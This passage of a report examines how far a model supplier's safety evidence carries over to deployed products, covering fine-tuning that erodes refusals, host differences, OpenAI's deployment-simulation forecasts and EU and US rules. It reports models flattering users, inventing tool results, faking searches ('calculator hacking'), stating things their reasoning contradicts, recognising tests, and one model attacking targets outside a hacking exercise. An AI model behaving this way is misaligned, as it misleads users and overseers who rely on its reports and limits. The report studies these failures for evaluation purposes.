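The risk also depends on what the developer's documents are about. A furniture shop's chatbot would rarely retrieve anything relevant to a question about explosives, which puts it close to the safest condition in the experiment. A chemical manufacturer's assistant might find the answer in the company's manuals. The manufacturer should test the finished product, including its real search system, on harmful questions about chemicals, and repeat the test after any large change to the documents.

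The supplier's results can also overstate the risk of a product that uses retrieval. An and colleagues found that attack prompts that got past models' safety training failed once the same models were given documents. Prompts designed around the retrieved passages worked better, so the product still needs its own red-teaming.

### Further training

A developer can also fine-tune a model, which means continuing its training on the developer's own examples, such as past replies to customers. In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that this can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, even if every example is harmless. According to *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), later work showed that the choice of harmless examples affects how much safety the model loses. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports the effect in two small models from 2023, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, after training on mathematics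 problems, on judging whether a text is positive or negative, and on computer code. The models lost more safety when the training data included some harmful examples.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews several proposed explanations for why fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training. One is that safety training mostly affects the first few words of a reply, so a small change can undo it. Another is that it relies on a small part of the network. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (November 2026) reports that a simple classifier can still tell from the model's internal activity whether a request is harmful, even as refusals decline. If so, fine-tuning has weakened the link between that information and refusal without erasing the information.

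Screening the training data for harmful content does not solve the problem, because the examples that cause it look innocent. The developer has to run the same safety tests before and after each round of training and compare the results. The supplier's safety score does not describe the fine-tuned model, because fine-tuning changes the weights. The score is still useful as a baseline if the supplier has published enough of its method for the developer to repeat the test.

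It is less clear how much safety a large commercial model loses when a customer fine-tunes it through the supplier's service. Results from Llama-2-7B are not enough to establish this, and the supplier may take precautions that the customer cannot see. *Unforgotten Safety* treats the loss as a kind of forgetting and adapts methods that help models retain old skills while learning new ones. A developer using such a method would still need the second test to check whether it had worked.

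### Hosting

When a supplier publishes a model's weights, any company with suitable hardware can run the model and sell access to it. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, lists 15 hosts for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The cost of a task varies up to 10.5-fold between them. Hosts may store the weights at lower numerical precision, rewrite the software that runs them or limit the length of answers to save money or time, and they sometimes introduce bugs.

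The differences became widely known in August 2025, when Artificial Analysis compared several hosts of gpt-oss-120b on the same benchmarks. Willison (2025) called some of the results surprising in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*. Durner reports in *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies* that Amazon's Bedrock scored about 10% below the leading host on a mathematics competition and 6.3 percentage points below on a set of science questions. A different host came first on each of the three benchmarks he mentions, and higher accuracies were reported later, so a developer could not have picked the best host once and kept it.

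Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, built a verifier for this problem. It sends a host a fixed set of requests and compares the replies with those from Moonshot's own service, as EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* explains. It concentrates on tool calls, in which the model uses another program, for example to search a database. It measures how closely the host matches Moonshot's service on when the model calls a tool, and whether the calls are correctly formatted.

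Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* gives results from 15 November 2025 for the model Kimi K2 Thinking. The model made 1,958 tool calls on Moonshot's standard service and 1,984 on its Turbo service. On the servers of another host, Fireworks, it made 1,703, or 13% fewer than on the standard service. Every call on all three was correctly formatted, so a developer who checked only the format would have missed the difference. Some variation is normal because the model's output is partly random, but Moonshot's two services differed by little more than 1%. The verifier measures how closely a host's results match those of Moonshot's service, so the count does not show whether the missing calls were needed. Moonshot also competes for customers with hosts such as Fireworks.

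The fault can also lie with the user or the model's developer rather than the host. In Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, Moonshot says that many complaints about low benchmark scores came from people using the wrong settings for how the model picks its words. Its service now enforces the right settings in the model's reasoning mode. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer who used the verifier on vLLM, a popular program for running models, recommends that users get newer versions of the Kimi models' chat templates. These files specify how to lay out a conversation for the model, and Kimi's had needed correcting.

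The broadest recent comparison is the *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) from Artificial Analysis, a company that does not sell Kimi. It covers 103 services running six open-weight models. Artificial Analysis runs the official weights on its own servers and compares each service with that reference on tool calling, scientific reasoning and questions about long documents. In November 2026, 24 of the 103 services scored significantly below the reference. If each comparison used a 95% confidence interval, only two or three would be expected to do so by chance.

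Some of the other 79 services may be worse than the reference. The margin of error on the combined score averages 4.3 points either way, so the test could miss a service that is a few points worse. The index also does not measure refusals. A service that matches the reference on all three kinds of task might still answer harmful requests more often, for example because its host applies different filters.

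A developer therefore needs to know which company runs the model, at what precision, with which settings and what limit on the length of answers. It should run its own tests through the service its customers will use. If it tested on the supplier's service and then moved to a cheaper host, the finished product would be untested.

### Changes after release

A developer's product can change even when the developer changes nothing, because the supplier can change how it runs the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes three faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and early September. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. Another occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English questions. The third could drop the most likely next word from the model's options.

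The first fault began on 5 August and at first affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine change on 29 August sent more traffic to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of requests. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Some had many, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server. The fault affected a smaller share of requests from developers who reached the model through other companies. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock, and it affected less than 0.0004% on Google's cloud service.

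Anthropic says that its evaluations did not capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Sampling error also helps explain the failure. In a test of 500 questions, a fault that affects 0.8% of requests would affect about four. If the model normally gets 80% right, the score has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so four extra wrong answers would be too few to notice. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Complaints from users eventually prompted the investigation, and Anthropic has since promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous testing on the systems that serve customers.

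A similar episode followed in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes in the software around the model:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code to make it faster. Its own tests had shown only a slight loss of quality, but users disliked the result, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.
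- On 26 March, it introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning, but only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A test that ran each task without a break would never have triggered it.
- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep final replies to 100 words or fewer unless the task needed more, and to keep the text between tool calls to 25. Several weeks of testing had found no harm. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction after four days.

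The problems did not affect direct access to the models through Anthropic's API. A developer testing Claude that way would have found nothing wrong while Claude Code users were getting worse results from the same weights. Anthropic controlled both the model and the product, but its tests still missed the problems at first.

Asking the supplier for a fixed version of a model protects a developer from unexpected changes to the weights, but not from server faults like those of 2025. A developer can guard against large failures by running a fixed set of its own tasks on the live product every day and watching for complaints. Small declines are much harder to detect. To have an 80% chance of noticing a fall in the success rate from 80% to 77%, a developer would need about 2,900 independent tasks before the change and another 2,900 after it. Reusing the same tasks would reduce that number, but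 many small firms still could not afford to run enough of them and would depend on the supplier to find the decline.

### Testing many configurations or supporting one

A supplier could answer much of this by testing its model in a varied sample of configurations and publishing the spread of results. It could not test every configuration, since ten sets of instructions, ten document collections, ten sets of training examples and ten hosts already make 10,000 combinations. If the model's rate of unsafe answers stayed below 1% with 50 very different document collections, a developer with another ordinary collection would have good reason to expect a similar rate. If the results varied widely, the developer would have reason to test its own configuration. Pooled studies of hiring tests help a new employer in the same way.

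This approach suits changes that many customers share, such as common hosts and typical instructions. It is weaker for private documents and training data, which the supplier has never seen and which may be unlike anything in its sample. Changes can also interact, so a model that is safe with either new instructions or new documents alone might be unsafe with both.

The supplier could instead define one supported configuration and test it thoroughly. Vishwarupe and colleagues similarly propose that laboratories test their models under the same fixed configurations and state which ones their claims cover. A developer that kept to the supported configuration could then rely on the supplier's evidence about both the model and the software around it. The supplier would have to keep that configuration stable and retest it after every change, including changes to its servers. The developer would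 still learn little from this evidence about its own users, and the Oxford trial showed how much users can affect the result.

Most developers also buy access to a model to adapt it. A supported configuration that excluded their own documents and instructions would be of little use to them, but a looser one would bring back the variation it was meant to remove. It may work best for the supplier to answer for behaviour within the configuration and the developer to retest anything outside it.

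Suppliers could also provide the test as well as the result, as Moonshot's verifier suggests. Moonshot publishes most of the verifier's checks, and the full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each. The company also lets hosts try new models before release. If suppliers did the same with safety tests, developers could rerun them after adding documents or training the model further. At present, a supplier's rules can prevent such testing. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left commercial models out of their experiment because the harmful questions would have violated the terms of service, and a developer might need the supplier's permission to test its own product this way.

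A test of this kind is easiest to mark for a host, because a host aims to copy the supplier's service exactly. A downstream developer usually wants some behaviour to change, so it has to decide which behaviour must stay the same. For example, a bank that fine-tunes a model to write in its house style would want the wording to change but would still want the model to refuse to help with fraud.

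## How well a developer can forecast its own model's behaviour in use

OpenAI both develops models and runs ChatGPT, so it can compare its tests of a new model with how the model behaves once ChatGPT users have it. Few suppliers are better placed to predict behaviour in use, but in April 2025 OpenAI did not foresee that an update would lead its model to flatter people. It has since developed a method of forecasting misbehaviour and published how far off its forecasts were.

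### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released the update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

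The update generally scored well on OpenAI's standard test sets, including those for behaviour, and the small number of users who got it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the experts who chat with each model before release said that it felt slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve a release measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI gave more weight to the good results than to the experts' concerns and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

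The A/B test provided evidence from real use of the right product. But it measured whether people liked the answers, through ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and people often like flattery. A larger test of the same kind would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

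OpenAI's Model Spec, its published standard for how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that the company had deployed a model whose goals differed so clearly from the ones it wanted. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics are good. The new tests should catch another sycophantic model, but they won't catch faults that nobody has thought to test for.

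### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI's newer method, deployment simulation, is partly meant to find such faults. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model. Cut each one off after a message from the user, which removes the model's reply and everything later.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in surroundings as close as possible to the real service.
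3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Add any new kinds to the list of known ones, fix the instructions for the model that grades the replies, and count. If 20 replies in 100,000 contain harassment, the forecast is 20 per 100,000.
5. After release, apply the same grading to real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

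The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. These involved the "Thinking" versions of four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, which reason before they answer. The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and nine were misaligned actions, such as inventing the result of a web search.

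Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts came before the researchers knew the outcomes. They registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They made the simulation more realistic and registered a second set on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use the second set. The researchers could not have adjusted those forecasts to match the outcomes, but the forecasts came too late to inform the decision to release the model.

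### How accurate the forecasts were

A developer deciding whether to release a model wants to know at least which problems will get worse. OpenAI's existing way to predict this was a set of hard prompts taken from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. For the kinds of content these prompts cover, the real rate of misbehaviour changed at least 1.5-fold from one model to the next in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them (92%) and the hard prompts in seven (54%). Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes that large.

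Three of the six wrong predictions from the hard prompts concerned extremist content, where every model had passed every test, so there was no difference to base a prediction on. The simulation's advantage also shrinks if small changes count, with 20 of 27 predictions right compared with 16 from the hard prompts.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold in forecasts of how often behaviours would occur. If the real rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7. Across 60 forecasts, predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

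That correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are about 100 times as common as others and any sensible forecast will reflect this. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that assumes nothing had changed since GPT-5.2, the previous model in the study.

The researchers had registered that assumption as the main benchmark to beat, and the simulation did not beat it. They scored each forecast by how probable it made the observed number of incidents. The simulation scored better for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour but not on average (p = 0.66). These are some of the rates, per 100,000 replies:

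| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Harassment | 56 | 37 | 63 |
| Stating things its own reasoning indicates are untrue | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

False statements about tools (first row) tripled, and the simulation forecast the new rate almost exactly. Anyone relying on GPT-5.2's rate would have missed the increase. The worst failure was on calculator hacking (last row), in which the model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was so far below GPT-5.2's rate that it implied the behaviour would almost disappear, but the rate tripled, to 21 times the forecast.

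The simulation did better than the no-change assumption for eight of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, but for only three of the nine whose rates changed less. OpenAI reasonably argues that the large changes matter most. But a developer doesn't learn which rates changed that much until after release, so it can't use this result to decide which forecasts to trust.

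The evidence that the simulation predicts rates better than the hard prompts do is also fairly weak. The simulation was closer for six of nine kinds of content (p = 0.047), but the researchers corrected mistakes in the analysis after seeing the outcomes and do not count the result as confirmation. For the forecasts they registered before release, the p-value was 0.13.

### Why the simulated surroundings caused the largest errors

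A forecast can be wrong because users ask the new model different things, or because the simulation does not reproduce the service accurately. To separate the two causes, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and the requests then matched real use, so any difference in the rates beyond chance had to come from the simulated surroundings. They also compared these results with GPT-5.4's replies to GPT-5.2's conversations, where only the requests were different.

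Most of the largest errors arose because the replies were generated under conditions that differed from real use. If the conditions had matched perfectly, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. The researchers mainly suspect the software they used to generate the replies, which differed from the software that serves ChatGPT. They have since fixed this. Tools are harder to reproduce, because a web search repeated weeks later may return different pages. Calculator hacking may have been especially hard to forecast because it consists of misusing a tool.

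Changes in what users asked mattered less, probably because people used ChatGPT in much the same way across models. The researchers warn that this may not hold when a new model can do something its predecessor could not. Rates also drifted while a single model was in service, often by more than they changed between models, so the researchers suggest replaying the most recent conversations available.

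This is encouraging for OpenAI, whose engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will ask. It is less reassuring for a downstream developer, because differences in the surrounding software produced large errors even when OpenAI was using its own model, tools and users' conversations. A product with its own instructions and documents differs from ChatGPT much more than OpenAI's simulation did.

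AI agents that write code are even harder to simulate, because one task can involve hundreds of tool uses, and running an untested model on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. The researchers used another model to simulate the tools, on about 120,000 tasks from OpenAI staff. At first, a judge model mistook the simulated version for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5% after the researchers gave the simulator the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to some services. A rate of 50% would mean the judge could not tell the two versions apart.

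### Forecasts in OpenAI's system cards

OpenAI now publishes some of these forecasts when it releases a model. In the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026), it estimated that 0.056% of the model's replies would potentially violate its harassment policy. It called the method experimental and said the estimates were sometimes significantly biased. The forecast covered the model alone, and OpenAI expected a lower rate in ChatGPT, where other safety systems also operate.

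The next step should have been to check that number. But OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, says the company had changed its simulation too much to compare the GPT-5.5 forecasts fairly with the real rates. OpenAI promised to prioritise such checks in future. Without the fifth step, a forecast is only one more declaration by the supplier. A developer that keeps improving its method could avoid this problem by running a copy of the old grading system alongside the new one.

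OpenAI checked the new simulation by replaying GPT-5.5's conversations through the same model. The median error was 1.2-fold for disallowed content and 1.5-fold for misaligned behaviour. This tests the simulated surroundings, but not whether the forecasts for GPT-5.6 were right.

Those forecasts compare the simulated rates of the two models. OpenAI picked out four significant changes, including a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. It used a lenient significance threshold of 0.1 and did not adjust for the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons, about two changes would pass that threshold by chance, so some of the four may not be real.

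### Models that recognise a test

A model that detects it is being tested may behave better than it does in use. To find out how recognisable tests are, the researchers gave separate copies of GPT-5.2 a mix of real conversations and transcripts of GPT-5.2 taking several kinds of test, including tests of deception, mathematics and programming, and asked which were tests. The copies identified 98.9% to 100% of the test transcripts, depending on the kind of test, and wrongly labelled 5.4% of the real conversations as tests. They labelled 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, about the same rate as for real ones.

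The model seems to have recognised the tests by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations that the model mislabelled came from people informally testing ChatGPT or asking for help with schoolwork.

These percentages measure whether the model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it does so unprompted or behaves differently as a result. In alignment tests, GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, depending on the group of tests, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. The true level of awareness could be higher, since a model may not write down everything that influences it.

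Newer models may make the problem worse, even in simulations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 coding tasks from the company's own staff. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of them, compared with 0.76% of the original conversations. Other models had produced the originals, so part of the gap may reflect how readily Astra mentions tests. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for its predecessor. When OpenAI left out tasks in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags, so the awareness it expressed does not explain the improvement, though unexpressed awareness might.

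Apollo Research, an outside laboratory, had only three days to test Astra for deception. The model expressed awareness of being tested in 41% of samples at one reasoning setting and 51% at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 attempts, and in two of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. It often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacked only when it correctly believed the targets were simulated, the result is weaker evidence of what it would do on a live network. The institute was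 still investigating.

### Failures that are rare or unexpected

OpenAI says that its simulations can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million conversations. If each of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT every week in 2025 had one conversation a week, that failure would happen about 50 times a week.

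The researchers suggest that future versions could sample more heavily from conversations where failures are likely, then correct for the oversampling. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 concerns weapons. A random sample of a million includes about 1,000 of these, but a developer could choose to replay 100,000 of them. If the model fails in five, its failure rate on weapons is one in 20,000. Such failures then occur in one in 20 million conversations overall, so the random sample would almost certainly have contained none.

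This works only if the developer knows where to look. A new tool can also cause failures that no old conversation would trigger. OpenAI therefore still relies on red-teaming and other targeted tests for rare but severe harms.

The search for new kinds of misbehaviour has a similar limit. After GPT-5.4's release, the researchers searched about 700,000 real conversations and found no new kinds. They calculated that the search would very probably have found any new kind that occurred in at least 0.003% of replies. At that rate, the sample would contain about 20 examples on average, and the calculation assumes that the search never misses a kind with ten or more. Little evidence supports this assumption. The researchers' one positive example, calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, was fairly common, and they showed only afterwards that a simulation would have revealed it.

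It is unclear whether a simulation would have stopped the GPT-4o update. The 20 tracked kinds of misbehaviour include encouraging emotional dependence and reinforcing delusions, but not ordinary flattery. The search for new kinds might have found flattery, but only if the model used for the search classified it as misbehaviour.

### Using a forecast based on someone else's conversations

The main study left out ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's coding product and all traffic through the API, which downstream developers use to build products. It also left out users who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data, and any conversations with attached files. The forecasts therefore describe a large part of OpenAI's consumer chat service. A bank's customers may ask a different mix of questions, and the reweighting formula shows how much that alone can change a failure rate. The bank will also have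 changed the model's configuration.

OpenAI simulated coding work using its own employees' tasks. In the Astra card, it calls the results an additional signal about risk inside the company rather than a direct measure of safety for customers.

An experiment with public data gives some idea of how much less accurate forecasts are when they are based on the wrong conversations. The researchers used WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 between older OpenAI models and people who got free access in return for agreeing to publication. They replayed 100,000 of these conversations with newer models and compared the results with real rates in ChatGPT. The average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold when they used recent ChatGPT conversations. If the real rate were 100 in 100,000, an average error would give a forecast of 41 or 244 with WildChat, and 57 or 175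 with recent conversations.

Some errors were much larger than that average. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) analysed WildChat forecasts for five OpenAI models and found that 95% were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. For six kinds of misbehaviour linked to tools and longer tasks, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. WildChat contains few such tasks. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

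WildChat is also a closer substitute for ChatGPT's conversations than most deployers would have for their own, because its users, like ChatGPT's, were members of the public chatting with OpenAI's models. A hospital's or an insurer's conversations may differ more from ChatGPT's, so a forecast made for ChatGPT could be less accurate there. Nobody has published the size of that error for a business product.

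Public conversations may be more useful for comparing models than for predicting rates of misbehaviour. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat conversations with 15 models from four developers and had an OpenAI model judge the replies. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic testing tool that uses invented scenarios, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of models the same way. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that the judge may have favoured OpenAI's models. Both methods may also mainly reflect common faults, so their agreement does not show that either predicts rare, serious failures. For individual kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5 models, replaying WildChat conversations identified the better of two models only 64% of the time.

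### Replaying a deployer's own logs

A deployer with records of past conversations can run the method itself, which avoids most of the drawbacks of relying on someone else's results. Suppose an insurer is considering a newer model for a chatbot that answers questions about claims. It could take 2,000 recent conversations that it has the right to use, remove names and policy numbers, and cut each one off after a customer's message. The new model would then write the next reply inside the insurer's product, with the same instructions, documents and settings. The insurer should simulate any tool that can change a record, or limit it to reading.

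The insurer should replay the same conversations with its current model as well, because the simulation itself may be inaccurate. Say the current model's original replies contained a serious error in 2% of cases, but its replayed replies do in 3%. The simulation is exaggerating errors by half. If the new model's replies contain errors in 4.5% of cases, the insurer can correct the forecast:

2% × (4.5% / 3%) = 3%

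This assumes that the simulation overestimates equally for both models, which the insurer can check only after the switch. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI similarly compares one simulation with another to remove errors they share.

The insurer also has to decide what counts as a failure, because OpenAI's 20 categories do not include misreading an excess or promising cover that the policy excludes. Claims staff could write the definitions and mark a few hundred replies by hand to check the model that grades the rest. Grading replies by how much customers would like them would repeat OpenAI's mistake with GPT-4o, since customers like to hear that their claim will succeed.

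The insurer would probably not see the model's full reasoning, which OpenAI's graders use to detect some kinds of dishonesty. Sheahan and Carroll found that hiding the reasoning raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty. An insurer worried about overconfident answers would do better to check them against its policies than to use another model to judge whether they sound honest.

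Finding no failures in 2,000 replies would rule out only failure rates above about 0.15%, more than twice GPT-5.4's rate of harassment in ChatGPT. For evidence about failures this rare, the insurer still depends on the supplier's larger samples and on deliberate attempts to provoke the failures.

A company launching its first chatbot has no such conversations to replay. It could start with customers' emails or transcripts of phone calls, but people may write to a chatbot differently. It would do better to run a small pilot and replay the conversations from that before expanding.

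Replaying a conversation also tests only the next reply. The customer's later messages were responses to the old model, so the simulation can't show whether people understand the new model's answers or act on them. OpenAI's researchers found no meaningful improvement in early attempts to simulate several turns, but they were forecasting the model's behaviour, whereas much of the loss in the Oxford trial occurred between the model's answer and the user's decision. The insurer therefore needs to grade a sample of real conversations after the switch and follow some of them through to the claim. It should keep the old model available until it has done this. OpenAI could reverse the GPT-4o update within days because it still had the previous version.

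## How rules divide the evidence between supplier and user

An insurer that tests a new model on its own past conversations does so by choice, but rules can require such checks. They can also require the supplier to share what it already knows. The EU's AI Act, the White House's instructions to US federal agencies and US regulators' guidance for banks all leave some checking to the user, but they differ in how much and in what the supplier has to tell the user.

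### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its heaviest duties for systems it classes as high-risk. These include software that ranks job applicants, assesses people's creditworthiness or identifies faces at a distance, and AI in some products that already need safety approval. The supplier, which the Act calls the provider, must test such a system before selling it. Under Article 10, the training and test data must take account of the geographical, behavioural and functional setting in which the supplier intends the system to be used. That means a type of setting, such as European recruitment agencies, rather than each customer's office.

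Article 13 requires the supplier to provide instructions for use that include the system's intended purpose, the accuracy the supplier measured and users can expect, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could change that accuracy. Where appropriate, the supplier must also give results for particular groups of people and specify the input data the system needs. If these rules had covered the first version of Epic's sepsis model, and Epic had known that the model did worse where more patients had cancer, Epic would have had to disclose this in the instructions. But outsiders found that weakness only after hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model.

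The deployer's duties are mostly in Article 26. The deployer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. If the deployer controls the input data, it must make sure they are relevant and representative enough for the system's purpose. If it has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or rights, it must stop using the system and tell the supplier and the authorities.

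The article does not require the deployer to test the system's accuracy before first using it. An employer could start using a CV-ranking program without trying it on any past applications and still comply. The employer would then monitor the program according to the supplier's instructions. If those covered software faults but not how well the people hired later performed, a careful employer could follow them and never learn whether the program picks good staff.

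Article 27 of the EU AI Act also requires some deployers to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. It applies to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and firms that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance, so it does not cover most private employers. The deployer must describe where, how often and on whom it will use the system, what harm the system could do to those people, who will oversee it, and how people can complain. The deployer can use the supplier's instructions to identify the system's own weaknesses.

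In similar cases, a deployer may rely on an earlier assessment or one the supplier carried out, as long as the deployer updates anything that has changed. The Act does not define "similar", whereas the American Uniform Guidelines set detailed conditions for using another employer's validity study. Deployers can probably copy little, because most of the assessment concerns their own procedures and the people they deal with, and a supplier is unlikely to know details such as who will handle complaints at a particular town hall.

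Under Article 72, the supplier must collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. Deployers may provide some of this data. The supplier can therefore notice faults too rare for any single customer to detect. But the article does not require the supplier to tell other customers what it learns, and it exempts the sensitive operational data of police forces. A supplier of facial recognition may therefore receive little data from the police, the users whose mistakes matter most.

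None of these four sets of duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reported that month. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other safety laws cover. Until then, a European employer has to negotiate for the information listed in Article 13.

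### What suppliers of general-purpose models must disclose

The Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots, have applied since August 2025, although suppliers of models already on sale by then have until August 2027 to comply. Suppliers must prepare the documents listed in Annex XI for the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, and hand them over when it asks. They must also prepare the documents listed in Annex XII and give them to downstream developers.

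| Information | AI Office (Annex XI) | Downstream developers (Annex XII) |
|---|---|---|
| Intended tasks, acceptable uses, licence | Yes | Yes |
| Architecture, size, formats of input and output | Yes | Yes |
| Type and origin of training and test data | Yes, in more detail | Yes |
| Training methods and main design choices | Yes | No |
| Computing power and energy used | Yes | No |
| Results of evaluations | Yes | No |
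| Red-teaming | Yes, for models with "systemic risk" | No |

The list for downstream developers therefore leaves out evaluation results. The AI Office is entitled to some results for every model these rules fully cover. For models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, it is also entitled to the evaluation criteria, metrics and methods. The Office must keep confidential information to itself, so a developer can't get the results from it.

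A developer could argue that it is owed more than the list. Article 53 also requires the supplier to give developers a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do, which seems hard to do without mentioning any test. Developers can complain to the AI Office if a supplier breaks the rules. But the supplier can withhold trade secrets, and a few sentences on known weaknesses might be enough to comply. Suppliers of free, open-source models owe developers neither the list nor the explanation, unless the model poses systemic risk.

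The omission matters less than it might because large suppliers publish many results anyway, and a developer has to test its own product regardless. But the developer has no right to detailed results, such as failure rates for each type of task, which it would need to reweight the supplier's figures to its own mix of tasks. It also has no right to the supplier's results on rare failures, which it would seldom have the resources to measure itself.

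A developer that builds a high-risk product on someone else's model becomes the provider of that product. Once the postponed rules apply, it will have to state the accuracy of the whole product under Article 13, regardless of what the model's supplier has told it. Article 25 extends the provider's duties to a deployer that changes a system's purpose. For example, a bank that used a general chatbot to decide who gets a loan would take on a provider's duties as well as a deployer's.

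### High-impact AI in American federal agencies

American federal agencies must do more before they use a system. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to meet the memorandum's minimum requirements or stop using the system, though an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing.

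The agency must test the system before use, in a way that reflects the results it expects in the real world. It must also write an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, expected benefit, risks and data quality, and have someone in the agency who did not work on the system review it. Once the system is in use, the agency must keep monitoring it, partly through human review, and look for changes in the system or in the conditions of use.

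Agencies buy much of their AI as a service and cannot see the model, its code or its training data. The memorandum does not exempt them from the test in these cases. It suggests that the agency send the service queries and examine the replies, or give the supplier test data and get the results back. For example, an agency that wants a program to sort disability claims could take 500 old claims decided by experienced staff, remove the decisions, run the claims through the program and compare its results with the staff's decisions. Like the hospitals' tests of Epic's alarm, this can be done without seeing the model.

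The other method is weaker because the supplier runs the test. If the agency sends the correct decisions with the claims, the supplier could adjust the program to fit them. The agency can guard against this by withholding the correct decisions and scoring the results itself.

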